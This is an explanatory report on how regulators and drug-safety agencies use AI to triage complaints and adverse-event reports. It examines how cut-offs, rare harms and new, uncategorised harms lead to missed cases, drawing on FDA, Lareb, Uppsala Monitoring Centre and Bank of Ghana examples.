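# AI triage of complaints and incident reports by oversight bodies: what it can miss, who can exploit it, and how to audit it

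## How oversight bodies sort reports, and what AI does in the process

Oversight bodies such as regulators, medicines agencies, ombudsmen and the operators of incident databases learn about much of the harm in their field from reports people send them. A report can be a consumer's complaint, a doctor's note of a suspected side effect or a notice that a machine has failed. Many bodies receive more reports than their staff can study closely, so they triage them, sorting them by how soon, or whether, a person will examine them.

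Oversight bodies receive large numbers of reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than 2 million reports a year of suspected harm from medicines, and the number keeps rising, according to Eglovitch (2024), in *Official*. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* reports that VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection of such reports, held 44 million in January 2026. Indonesia's financial regulator, the Otoritas Jasa Keuangan, handled 520,000 requests and complaints in 2022 with a staff of 50, according to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *Financial consumer protection suite with next-generation, AI-powered, chatbot-supported complaints management system* (2024). That is 10,400 a year for each member of staff, or about 40 every working day.

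Oversight bodies receive different kinds of reports, as three invented examples show. A shopkeeper in Accra sends the central bank a WhatsApp message saying that a lender has taken the same loan repayment twice. This is a consumer complaint, and a clerk can check it against a bank statement. A pharmacist tells a medicines agency that a woman of 70 went into liver failure three weeks after she started a new antibiotic. This is an adverse-event report, and often nobody can tell from the report alone whether the drug was to blame, since the woman may have had other medicines or an older illness. A hospital secretary notices that an AI transcription tool has added a drug to a patient's notes that the doctor never mentioned, and reports it to a public database of AI incidents.

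### From intake to closure

At intake, someone has to turn a web form, email, phone call or chat into a record with fields such as the person, product, date and severity. AI can do much of this. A chatbot can ask the questions, and a language model can translate the answers and extract facts from free text. Sometimes a simpler method is enough. The patient's age was missing from 22% of FDA drug reports in 2002 and 44% in 2018, which makes it harder to monitor drug safety in children. *Natural Language Processing in FDA Post-Marketing Activities* (Ma, 2025) describes a rule that searched each narrative for a number followed by "years" or "years old" and kept the first it found. Across the reports from 2002 to 2018, it supplied an age for a million more and more than doubled the number known to concern children under six. The share with no age fell only from 37% to 27%, because the remaining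 narratives contained none. The rule is likely to make errors when a narrative opens with the mother's age, which could be recorded as her newborn's. If a chatbot treats a complaint as a question and answers it, the complaint may never become a report.

The next step is to remove duplicates, because the same event can reach the FDA from the patient, the patient's doctor and the manufacturer, which is legally required to pass on the reports it receives. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, found that duplicates often differ in the fields staff need to match them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, lists a program for this in its inventory of AI uses, under the title *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. The program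 runs over every past and incoming drug report, extracts clinical details from the narrative, combines them with the form's fixed fields and estimates the probability that two records describe the same case.

Ma reports on another method, which converts each narrative into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. With the similarity threshold at 0.73, it caught 96% of true duplicates and correctly kept apart 96% of the pairs that were not duplicates. But a thousand reports form 499,500 pairs, so if 4% of unrelated pairs crossed the threshold, a program working without human review would wrongly link about 20,000. Ma presents the method as a possible support for expert reviewers. A wrong link removes one patient from the count, while a missed duplicate counts one patient twice. Duplicates are more common in some kinds of report. According to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance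 databases*, between 2000 and 2010 about 2.5% of the reports that researchers could check in the WHO database were duplicates, but the share was 5% for those with a fatal outcome and 11% for those taken from the published literature.

Staff then code the report by product, type of harm and severity, using standard categories. Language models suit this work, and the World Bank's *Innovative data-driven approaches for more proactive market conduct supervision* lists cleaning, classifying and validating complaints among their uses. A wrong code can send the report to the wrong desk or leave it out of a count that would have raised an alarm. A harm with no code of its own ends up under the nearest one or under "other".

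In the scoring step, a model gives each report a priority score that sets its place in the ranking. Nobody can measure importance directly, so developers train the model to predict a stand-in for it. *Trust but Verify* (2024), by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes two examples from the FDA. In one project, experts had graded reports on a five-point scale by how likely it was that the drug caused the event, and the model predicted the grade. In another, the model predicted whether a report was of the kind that reviewers had previously used to support a change to a drug's label. Ball and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, judge that neither model performs well enough to run without expert review.

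A score can also be wrong without anyone intending it. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body that issues drug-safety guidance, describes an unpublished example in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). An AI triage system was rating some serious cases as non-serious. Drug-safety specialists used a technique that shows which words most affect a prediction and found that the drug's name was influential. The missed cases all involved over-the-counter medicines, and the model was in effect treating a familiar brand name as evidence that nothing serious had happened.

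Once the AI has scored the reports, those below a certain rank or score, called the cut-off, get no human review. A manager may set the cut-off deliberately, or it may fall wherever staff run out of time.

A reviewer reads the reports above the cut-off. AI can summarise the case, highlight passages or collect related records, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a chain of steps with little prompting) could do all three and recommend an outcome. The summary may omit a crucial detail, such as that the symptoms began before the first dose. Reviewers also disagree with one another. When FDA researchers merged the five grades of causation into two groups, "likely or possible" and "unlikely or unassessable", all three experts agreed on only 61% of the reports.

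In the last step, closure, the body opens an inquiry, refers the matter elsewhere, files the report with similar ones or does nothing. AI can propose the outcome and draft the reply. A premature closure is hard to notice because a report that looks trivial on its own may matter a good deal when ten similar ones arrive the following month.

### Measuring a ranking

Suppose an oversight body receives 1,000 reports in a month, 50 of which deserve attention, and its staff have time to read 200. A model ranks all 1,000, and the staff read the top 200.

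| | Deserve attention | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off (staff read them) | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Below the cut-off (nobody reads them) | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The cut-off is rank 200, and the 800 reports below it are the low-ranked reports. Prevalence is the share of all incoming reports that deserve attention, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of the reports deserving attention that the model places above the cut-off, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of reports above the cut-off that deserve attention, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Moving the cut-off usually improves either recall or precision and worsens the other. If the staff read 400 reports, they would find more of the 50 but also spend more time on reports that don't deserve attention.

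The staff learn the precision by reading all 200 reports, but they do not learn the recall, because the ten missed reports are among the 800 that nobody opened. The body cannot count the missed reports without opening some of those 800.

### How a queue becomes a filter

When an AI tool only reorders a queue, someone still reads every report, but a mistake can delay an urgent case from Monday to Thursday. With a cut-off, a mistake can mean that no one ever sees the case. In principle these are different products with different risks, and an oversight body may well buy the reordering kind because it seems safer.

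A system that only ranks reports can end up filtering them out if volume grows and staffing doesn't, even though the software hasn't changed. If a team receives 1,000 reports a month and can read them all, the ranking affects only the order in which it reads them. If volume rises to 1,250 a month, the team leaves 250 unread in the first month, nearly all of them low-ranked. In the second month these compete with 1,250 new arrivals, many of which rank higher, and the backlog grows to 500. After a year it reaches 3,000. Nobody chose a cut-off, and the official procedure may still be that a human reviews every report.

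Staff cuts have the same effect. HHS compiled its 2025 AI inventory while its leadership was moving to shrink the workforce, and FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, found that the inventory included pilots meant to ease staff shortages. Growth in the number of firms to supervise also has this effect. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, as PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports.

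### Systems in use or on trial

According to Eglovitch, the FDA's Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) has three main functions: drawing a timeline of each case from the narrative, finding duplicates, and classifying reports by whether they contain enough information for a reviewer to assess them. CIOMS adds that the platform colours the relevant passages in the text and offers several filters. Its stage of development is less clear. Eglovitch dates the launch to 2022, but HHS's 2024 inventory entry, *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*, lists the system as in "Acquisition and/or Development" and gives no implementation date. Ball and colleagues mention operational pilots of such tools, which may explain the difference.

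HHS lists help with prioritisation as one purpose of InfoViP, but the tool sorts reports by the quality of their information, not the severity of the harm. A family's two-line account of a death would probably fall into the lowest class. HHS gives no error rate for the classes and does not say whether reviewers still read the reports in the lowest one. If reviewers use the filters to set those reports aside, InfoViP acts as a cut-off, even if its designers did not intend it to.

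The agency's other tool handles field alert reports, in which drug manufacturers notify the FDA of quality problems, such as contamination, in products already on the market. Since October 2024, a model the FDA built in-house has classed these reports as low, medium or high risk, according to HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support*. It also points reviewers to clusters of problems and to rare events. A companion system, described in HHS's *FAR-based Facility Signal Detection Tool*, has identified problem clusters for triage since June 2024. HHS describes the risk tool as having a "Human-in-the-Loop", but does not state whether a low rating delays, shortens or ends a report's review. It also does not explain what counts as risk or how often a low rating proves wrong. Documentation of the training data was only partly complete in 2024. HHS classed both tools as neither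 rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, although they help triage reports of defective medicines. HHS has since posted an inventory for 2025, so these details may be out of date.

The FCA's plans are more ambitious and less definite. Its work programme for 2026/27 includes using generative AI to improve the triage of information from firms, PYMNTS reports. In June its chief executive, Rathi (2026), spoke in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* of exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. Those rows are trading data, not reports of harm, so choosing which patterns to examine is related to sorting reports but is a different task. Agents could also review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps for staff, according to a draft speech for October described in EconoTimes' *U.K.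 Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). The draft gives no timetable, and it leaves judgments about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system to human specialists. The FCA has not publicly settled whether a person would still see cases that the agents do not flag, which is the most important detail for triage.

Officers at the Bank of Ghana, the country's central bank, used to copy complaints into Excel from email, phone, WhatsApp, an early chatbot and visits in person, then forward them to other departments by email or memo. The prototype that Cambridge SupTech Lab arranged with two technology firms, Proto and Winnow, replaced this with a chatbot for intake, a shared case-management system, and automatic categorisation and triage. Local financial institutions could also log in to see and answer the complaints that concerned them. The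 Lab lists as a benefit that the system can "filter the number of inquiries and complaint tickets" that supervisors must manage, but it does not explain what rule the filter follows or what share of complaints it holds back. The published accuracy figure of 99% is for the language models, not the triage. The Lab also warns that the prototype ran on an English model with translation, which may lose the subtleties of complaints in other languages. In December 2024 the Bank of Ghana was taking steps to buy the system for full use.

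### The case for AI triage

The manual sorting that AI would replace is often poor. Cambridge SupTech Lab found that the Bank of Ghana's manual process duplicated effort and risked overlooking complaints, even though the bank had only about 2,400 a year. Robert Ball of the FDA, the lead author of *Trust but Verify*, called the agency's handling of adverse-event reports "a very manual process" in the talk that Eglovitch covered. In Indonesia, each member of staff has 40 requests and complaints a day, which leaves 12 minutes for each if they do nothing else in an eight-hour day. The 61% agreement among FDA experts came from a careful study, and tired staff working through a backlog are unlikely to do better.

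Another argument for AI triage is speed. Most financial supervisors see complaints only after firms have added them up into monthly or quarterly reports, the World Bank notes, and by then a scam may be over. Software that reads each complaint on arrival could alert supervisors within days. About a fifth of the world's regulators already use AI for complaints or are exploring it, according to a 2026 count cited by the World Bank. The Bank and the Lab both help build such systems, and they mostly list what the systems can do, without showing that any oversight body caught a harm sooner by using one.

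The evidence is firmer for simpler tasks, such as finding duplicate reports. According to Ball and colleagues, FDA reviewers accepted the duplicate finder but resisted a model that judged causation, although the developers had involved them in both. A reviewer can confirm a suspected duplicate fairly easily by comparing the two records, but checking a causation judgment means redoing the whole assessment, which cancels the time saved. Priority scores are closer to causation judgments, because a reviewer can only check a low score by reading the report.

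Sorting reports without AI also affects which harms a body misses, whether staff read them in order of arrival or start with those from persistent complainants and familiar firms. In the example of 1,000 reports, staff who picked 200 at random would find about 10 of the 50 that deserve attention, compared with 40 using the model. Even a mediocre ranking can beat random selection. A body needs to compare the reports its model would leave unread with those its staff leave unread now, but few bodies have a record of either.

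## Rare harms: what a good average score can hide

A ranking can beat random selection overall and still miss one harm almost completely. This is most likely with rare harms, which are known kinds of harm that appear in very few reports. A medicine that destroys the liver of one patient in 50,000 may produce ten reports in a year, too few to have much effect on an average score. An oversight body could therefore publish an excellent score for a triage model that ranks all ten too low for anyone to read.

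### Ten reports among 100,000

Suppose a medicines agency receives 100,000 reports in a year and ten of them describe this liver failure. A program that labelled every report "not liver failure" would miss all ten and still be right 99.99% of the time. Accuracy, the share of reports that a model classifies correctly, is therefore almost useless as a measure when the target is rare. Niklas Norén, head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the World Health Organization, gives the same warning in the centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*. He notes that a program for finding duplicate reports would have very high accuracy even if it never found one, because nearly all pairs of reports are unrelated.

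A model that flags nine of the ten liver reports and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of liver reports and other reports. In the agency's real stream, where liver reports are much rarer, the same model flags nine liver reports and about 5,000 others. Its precision is then 0.18%, and staff read more than 550 reports for each liver report they find.

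The same calculation can be done for a real model. In *Applying machine learning to pharmacovigilance data*, Barus, Schiro and colleagues (2026) used French reports about the blood thinner warfarin to train a model that separates bleeding in the stomach or gut from reactions without bleeding. Of the 262 reports in the test set, 148 were about such bleeding. The model found 118 of these and wrongly flagged 55 of the other 114, giving a recall of 80% and a precision of 68%. But this is a well-known harm of warfarin, and it made up 56% of the test set. With the same error rates and a harm that appears in 1% of reports, precision would fall to 1.6%. The paper reports the true and false positives and negatives, so anyone can check this.

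Developers often summarise a ranking by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the share of unimportant reports that the model wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen important report a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Staff can miss every report of a rare harm even when the model's AUC is excellent. Suppose the ten liver reports sit at ranks 8,001 to 8,010. Each outranks 92% of the other reports, so the model's AUC for liver failure is 0.92, but staff stop at rank 5,000 and read none of them. The AUC averages over every cut-off, including many that the agency could never staff, while only the cut-off set by staff numbers matters to the ten patients.

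Combining different harms in one score hides the loss further. Say that 2,000 of the 100,000 reports deserve attention, including the ten. A model that finds 1,700 of the other 1,990 and none of the ten has a recall of 85.0%. Finding all ten as well would raise it to 85.5%. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a paper on AI in clinical medicine, proposes reporting the gap between performance on common cases and performance on rare ones. In this example the gap would be about 85 percentage points.

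*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical imaging competition to spot early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet in which such changes are rare. The organisers scored each entry as if one image in a hundred showed the disease. On held-out parts of the training images, a University of Tokyo team had an average AUC of 0.946. On the organisers' separate development images, its AUC was 0.77, and at the cut-off that caught 90% of the diseased images, its precision was 1.1%, about the same as picking images at random. Part of the drop came from differences between hospitals rather than rarity, but precision was low for most of the 11 teams that finished.

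Rare harms are also harder for a model to learn. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples, and ten reports in 100,000 contribute very little to that total. Developers can copy the rare examples so that they count for more in training, but the copies describe the same ten patients. The model may still miss a report about an eleventh patient who has different symptoms or whose doctor describes them in other words.

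Rarity doesn't always make a ranking worse. *EveryQuery* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about patients' futures from their hospital records. Across three sets of records, its AUC was higher for rarer outcomes. An older type of model, which simulates what might happen to a patient next, showed no such advantage, and on one of the three sets it did worse on rarer outcomes. One possible reason is that rare outcomes are often dramatic, with warning signs that stand out in the records. Newer models may well rank rare harms better than the ones in the older triage studies. But a higher AUC doesn't remove the problem of prevalence, and somebody has to know of the outcome to ask the model about it.

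### What the Dutch figures mean

The Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb, which collects reports of side effects, has published a detailed test of a triage model. Trained assessors at Lareb already sort reports by hand. Reports they mark as a "case" get in-depth clinical review, while staff code each "non-case" and store it in the database without that review. Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, trained a model to predict the assessors' marks.

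They used 49,928 reports that Lareb received between March 2019 and April 2022, excluding vaccine reports, which had different criteria. Assessors had marked 18,236 of them (36.5%) as cases. For each report, the model had 175 features, or pieces of information, including the drug's name, the patient's age and weight, whether the reaction was serious, and whether the drug's official product information already listed it. Another 33 features recorded whether the free text contained words that Lareb's experts considered important, and one was the number of characters in that text.

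The best model combined 100 decision trees, each of which sorts reports through a series of yes-or-no questions using at most 100 of the 175 features. The researchers trained it on 34,589 reports, copying cases at random until both groups were the same size, and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.921 (95% confidence interval 0.918 to 0.925), compared with 0.75 for Lareb's previous model.

That comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage. The earlier model learned from 30,424 reports, of which only 4.7%, about 1,400, were cases. It also used a different definition of a case, which was any report that staff had discussed at Lareb's signal detection meeting. (A signal is information suggesting a possible new risk that needs investigation.) Lieber and colleagues describe the new definition as narrower, although it covers almost eight times the share of reports. They say the change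 of definition and the larger number of cases may have contributed to the improvement, and conclude that the language processing contributed only minimally.

The study also gives an accuracy of 84.8%, a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 86.4%. Together, these figures imply that 63.5% of reports count as "positive", the group that precision and recall describe. That does not fit the conclusion most readers would draw, that the model missed about 14% of the reports that needed review. To derive the 63.5%, let *p* be the share of reports that are positive. The model misses 13.6% of the positives, which is 0.136*p* of all reports. A precision of 89.3% means that it also wrongly labels 0.864*p* × (1/0.893 − 1), or 0.1035*p*, of all reports as positive. Errors therefore total 0.2395*p*. An accuracy of 84.8% means that errors make up 15.2% of all reports, so *p* is 0.152 / 0.2395, or 63.5%.

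Cases made up 36.5% of the reports, so the 63.5% exactly matches the share of non-cases. If cases had been the positive group, the published precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 91.3%. Most likely, the software treated "non-case" as the positive group, so the published recall is the share of unimportant reports that the model correctly set aside. The table shows the results for the 15,339 test reports, reconstructed on that assumption. Rounding in the published percentages could shift each count by around ten.

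| | Needed review | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: send to review | 4,594 | 1,324 | 5,918 |
| Model: store without review | 1,008 | 8,413 | 9,421 |
| Total | 5,602 | 9,737 | 15,339 |

On this reading, the model missed 1,008 of the 5,602 reports that needed review, or 18%. Its recall was 82% and its precision 78%.

The published AUC of 0.92 also supports this reading. If the scores of cases and non-cases each follow a bell curve of the same width, a model that catches 82% of cases and correctly sets aside 86.4% of non-cases has an AUC of about 0.92. The ordinary reading would imply about 0.97.

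Some doubt remains because the study's F1 score doesn't fit either reading. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, and the published 89.3% and 86.4% should give 0.88, but the published score is 0.89. At least one of these numbers is slightly off, and a misprint elsewhere could in principle explain the whole mismatch. The article carries no correction notice. The 18% is therefore an inference from the published numbers, and Lareb could confirm or refute it by publishing the four counts, as Barus and colleagues did.

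Even with 18% of cases missed, the model is useful, because staff would find the other 82% by reading 39% of the reports. Lieber and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's index, which is the share of cases caught plus the share of non-cases correctly set aside, minus one. The index gives equal weight to missing 1% of cases and unnecessarily reviewing 1% of non-cases. A safety agency would probably weigh them differently. On the same bell-curve assumption, staff would have to read about 57% of all reports to catch 95% of cases.

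The kinds of cases the model missed matter more than the exact percentage, but the study does not break down the missed 18%. If the model missed cases more or less at random, a serious harm with 20 reports would almost certainly have some above the cut-off. If it missed the same kind each time, it could miss all 20. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility, because the drug's generic name was one of the most important features. A medicine's unremarkable record could therefore lower the score of its first alarming report, much as familiar brand names did in the CIOMS example.

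The model also had individual features for only 99 reactions. The researchers dropped features with a variance of 0.0001 or less, which for a yes-or-no feature corresponds to about one report in 10,000, or five in the whole collection. A rare reaction without its own feature could still score highly if the reporter marked it as serious or the product information didn't list it, since the model had features for both, but earlier reports of the same reaction couldn't raise its score.

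The feature for text length has a different problem. Lieber and colleagues added it because they expected cases to have longer descriptions, and it turned out to be among the most important. They explain that this is because Lareb adds follow-up information to the same text field, and staff ask for follow-up more often when a case interests them. The length of a report in the training data therefore partly reflected a decision that staff had already made.

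A newly arrived report has no follow-up yet, so in live use an interesting one would be shorter, and look less important, than the interesting ones the model learned from. Unless the researchers removed the follow-up from the test reports, which the article does not mention, the AUC of 0.921 overestimates how well the model would sort new reports. Nobody outside Lareb can tell by how much. Training and testing the model on each report as it read on the day it arrived would show the difference.

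Lieber and colleagues suggest that Lareb could adjust the cut-off to the number of reports, so that in busy periods assessors would review only those with a very high probability of being a case. But they also write that assessors would still need to review the reports, and under such a cut-off many would go unreviewed. The cut-off would also rise fastest during a surge of reports, for example after a publicised drug scare. A report of a rare harm from an unrelated medicine would then need a higher score than in a quiet month for an assessor to read it.

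### Harms too rare to count

Drug-safety agencies have a second safeguard, disproportionality analysis, which counts reports without needing anyone to read them. It compares how often a reaction appears in reports for one drug with how often it appears in reports for all others. It can detect a harm even if triage ranked every report of it low, provided that staff or software coded and stored the reports, as Lareb does with its non-cases.

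However, the method needs a minimum number of reports. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* gives the rule for the reporting odds ratio, a measure that the European Medicines Agency uses. The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval must be at least 1, and at least three reports must mention both the drug and the reaction. A new drug might have 50 reports, two of them of liver failure, in a large database where liver failure appears in one report in 1,000. The odds of liver failure in reports are about 42 times as high for this drug as for the others, and the lower end of the interval is about 10. The rule would still not flag the drug, because only two of its reports mention liver failure.

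Uppsala Monitoring Centre requires the lower end of the interval for its measure, the information component, to be above zero. It sets no explicit minimum number of reports, but the formula shrinks ratios based on few reports, which has nearly the same effect. If no reports of a drug and reaction pair were expected, the lower end is about −0.3 after two reports and 0.8 after three. Some researchers use a stricter test. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of drugs used in heart failure and high blood pressure, accepted a signal only when four different methods all detected it.

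A minimum number of reports is useful because a database covers thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions, and many pairs turn up once or twice by coincidence. Without a minimum, assessors would be overwhelmed by false alarms. But when a harm has only one or two reports, counting can't make up for a low priority score. Someone has to read the report and realise what it might mean. According to Lieber and colleagues, most of Lareb's signals still come from assessors reading individual reports.

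Uppsala Monitoring Centre has tried to get more out of small numbers of reports with vigiRank, a model that ranks drug-reaction pairs using several kinds of evidence besides disproportionality. A pair's score rises with the number of reports that are nearly complete, recent or contain a narrative, and with the number of countries where the pair is more common than expected. In May 2014 the centre applied the model to new drugs and serious reactions, considering only pairs with at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. Staff worked down the list from the top, in a stage that lasts about two weeks.

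*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) reports that staff assessed 194 pairs, and 6 of them (3.1%) became signals. Between 2009 and 2013, when the centre relied on disproportionality alone, 1,592 assessments led to 19 signals (1.2%). With the new ranking, an assessment was therefore about two and a half times as likely to yield a signal. Few triage studies can show such a gain in live work. However, the result rests on only six signals, and the staff and working methods had changed between the two periods. Caster and colleagues call for independent verification.

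The 3.1% measures precision. Recall is unknown, because staff never assessed the lower-ranked pairs. The lowest score they assessed was 0.061, and most pairs in VigiBase score below that. A pair whose only evidence is disproportionality scores 0.023. Under the old procedure, it would have reached an assessor the first time it crossed the statistical threshold, but under vigiRank staff stopped well before reaching it. The two-country rule also excludes a harm so far reported in only one country, such as a reaction to a medicine sold in a single market.

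A model for the FDA's reports raises a similar difficulty. *Towards Automating Adverse Event Review* (Muñoz, Dal Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which was meant to predict which reports would be most useful to safety reviewers. Its performance was modest, though better than ranking reports by how many fields the sender had filled in. According to Lieber and colleagues, the strongest predictors were a reaction on a list of designated medical events, which are serious reactions that agencies watch for closely, and a "positive dechallenge", meaning the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug.

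Both predictors make medical sense, and a reviewer would look for them too, but they favour harms that are already on a list and harms that go away. A patient who dies or permanently loses their sight can't recover after stopping the drug, so the report can't contain a positive dechallenge. The list will catch some of these cases, but neither predictor would help identify a rare, irreversible harm that isn't on it. A harm that has no category is even more likely to be missed.

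### Testing on too few examples

An oversight body needs examples of rare harms to test how its model handles them, but by definition it has few. Suppose the agency tests its model on the ten liver reports and the model puts all ten above the cut-off. A model with a true recall of only 74% would do this about one time in 20. If the model puts only eight above the cut-off, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

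Studies in other fields have met the same limit. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), 10 of the 52 findings that the models had to detect were rare, appearing in under 1% of examinations. Some had between 3 and 21 positive examples, and the study reports that sampling noise dominates such estimates. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which is about AI diagnosis of rare diseases, calculates that researchers would need about 26,600 patients with ultrarare diseases to certify that a model is right 80% of the time on the tenth of cases it is most confident about.

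Developers usually respond by enriching the test set, which means adding examples of the rare harm until it is more common than in the real stream. CIOMS explains how this can inflate both precision and recall. Precision goes up because the target is more common, as with the liver reports. Recall goes up if the developers find the extra examples with a shortcut, such as a keyword search, because the shortcut tends to find the easy ones. A search for "liver failure" would miss a nurse's report that the patient had turned yellow and become confused.

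Duplicate detection shows how much the choice of test examples matters. Uppsala Monitoring Centre tested its new method on several independent sets of known duplicates. For reports about medicines, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* found a recall of 86% on one set and 40% on another. A developer with only the first set would have published the higher figure in good faith. For vaccine reports, recall varied much less, from 80% to 85%.

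Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn against test sets that lack difficult positive examples or have an unrealistic balance of common and rare cases. They propose that developers examine individual cases in a structured way as well as calculating statistics, and they offer a checklist for organisations buying or building a rare-event model. CIOMS recommends checking whether a model gets the hard cases right or only the trivial ones, and reviewing its mistakes one by one. Ten liver reports are too few to estimate recall, but a pharmacist could read all ten in an hour and see, for example, that the three the model ranked lowest were all handwritten letters from relatives.

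Norén and his colleagues also argue for setting targets according to how much harm each kind of error can do. CIOMS shows why by comparing a missed duplicate report, which has little or no effect on patients, with late detection of a very serious harm from a medicine that huge numbers of people take. Such late detection is very rare but can be disastrous. If a triage model is penalized equally for both mistakes, training will mainly reduce the common one.

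### Manual triage misses rare harms too

People also overlook rare things. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a target disproportionately often when it seldom appears, and they call this the low-prevalence effect. Jaspers and colleagues cite it as a reason to develop detection software. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, and reading reports is a different task, but a clerk who has read hundreds of routine complaints in a week may have the same problem.

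In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Norén points out that people at work also get hungry, bored and distracted. He describes reviewers who checked the output of a very sensitive duplicate finder. It flagged almost every true duplicate, but also so many false ones that the reviewers grew numb and missed real duplicates it had flagged.

None of these studies measured whether people or a model find more of the rare harms in the same stream of reports. The vigiRank comparison comes closest, but it compares two ways of ranking reports, with human assessors reviewing the results of both. The Lareb study treated the assessors' marks as correct, so it counted every disagreement as the model's mistake. Lieber and colleagues accept that the marks are subjective and that assessors may differ. Some of the 1,324 non-cases that the model apparently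 flagged for review could be harms that an assessor missed, and some of the 1,008 cases it was scored as missing may never have needed review.

Lareb could check whether rare harms are being missed with fairly little effort. Assessors could give a full clinical review to a random sample of reports from three groups: those that only the model would have set aside, those that only the assessors did, and those that both did. The third group is the largest, with about 8,400 of the 15,339 test reports, and it is the one where a rare harm would not show up in any of the published figures.

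## New kinds of harm that fit no category

A new kind of harm can escape notice even when hundreds of reports describe it. The triage system has no category for it and no past examples, so the reports end up scattered across old categories. A rare harm such as liver failure can be missed because only ten reports mention it, but an assessor who samples unread reports can recognise it because medicine already has a name and a code for it, which a new harm lacks.

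Suppose a financial regulator receives 10,000 complaints a month, and banks add an AI assistant to their apps. The assistant sometimes tells customers that it has cancelled a payment when it hasn't. In the first month 60 people complain about this, and staff or software file their complaints under four existing headings.

| Category | Usual complaints per month | Complaints about the assistant | Typical random variation |
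|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees | 1,200 | 24 | 35 |
| Customer service | 1,500 | 18 | 39 |
| Payment errors | 900 | 12 | 30 |
| Other | 300 | 6 | 17 |

Chance alone typically moves a monthly count by about its square root, so the extra complaints look like normal variation in all four categories. The 60 complaints would be obvious in a category of their own, where the usual number is zero. A model trained on the regulator's past decisions would probably also rank most of them low, since a dispute over one late fee has rarely led to an inquiry. Disproportionality analysis wouldn't help, because it counts codes and these complaints have no code in common.

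### Forced choice among old categories

Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories. They divide 100% of the probability among those categories, so a complaint that fits none of them is assigned to the closest one. It might then be recorded as an ordinary complaint about late fees, with no sign of how poor the fit was.

An obvious fix is to add a "none of these" option. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) provides evidence on how well this works. OWASP is a software-security organisation, and its list ranks the main risks of applications built on large language models (LLMs). Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the list, collected 6,639 incidents: 6,297 from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama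 405B and DeepSeek V3) each read every incident and assigned it to one of 20 entries or marked it "out of scope".

The models classified 2,394 incidents (36%) as out of scope by consensus. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But only 342 incidents came from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of those out of scope must have come from the vulnerability databases, where a keyword search had picked up anything that mentioned AI. Most of these incidents are therefore probably software notices, with a much smaller number of serious harms among them.

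One author then labelled 1,200 of the incidents from their text alone, before seeing the models' votes. These labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overrode the consensus on 553 incidents (46%), so in roughly 350 cases the reviewer switched to the models' label. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the models were right in those cases or the reviewer deferred to them. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories. The share of correct labels ranged from 93% for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) to 13% for attacks on the numerical indexes that AI systems use to look up text.

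About 38% of the reviewer's 1,200 incidents fit none of the 20 entries. One of the language models labelled 49% of these "out of scope" and filed the rest under entries where they didn't belong. The project's base classifier recognised none, because it never used that label. This seems inconsistent with the 2,394 incidents that carry the label, unless the label came only from the three models' vote.

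Category schemes also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scheme based on AI methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Regular revision would prevent this, but counts from before and after a revision would no longer be comparable.

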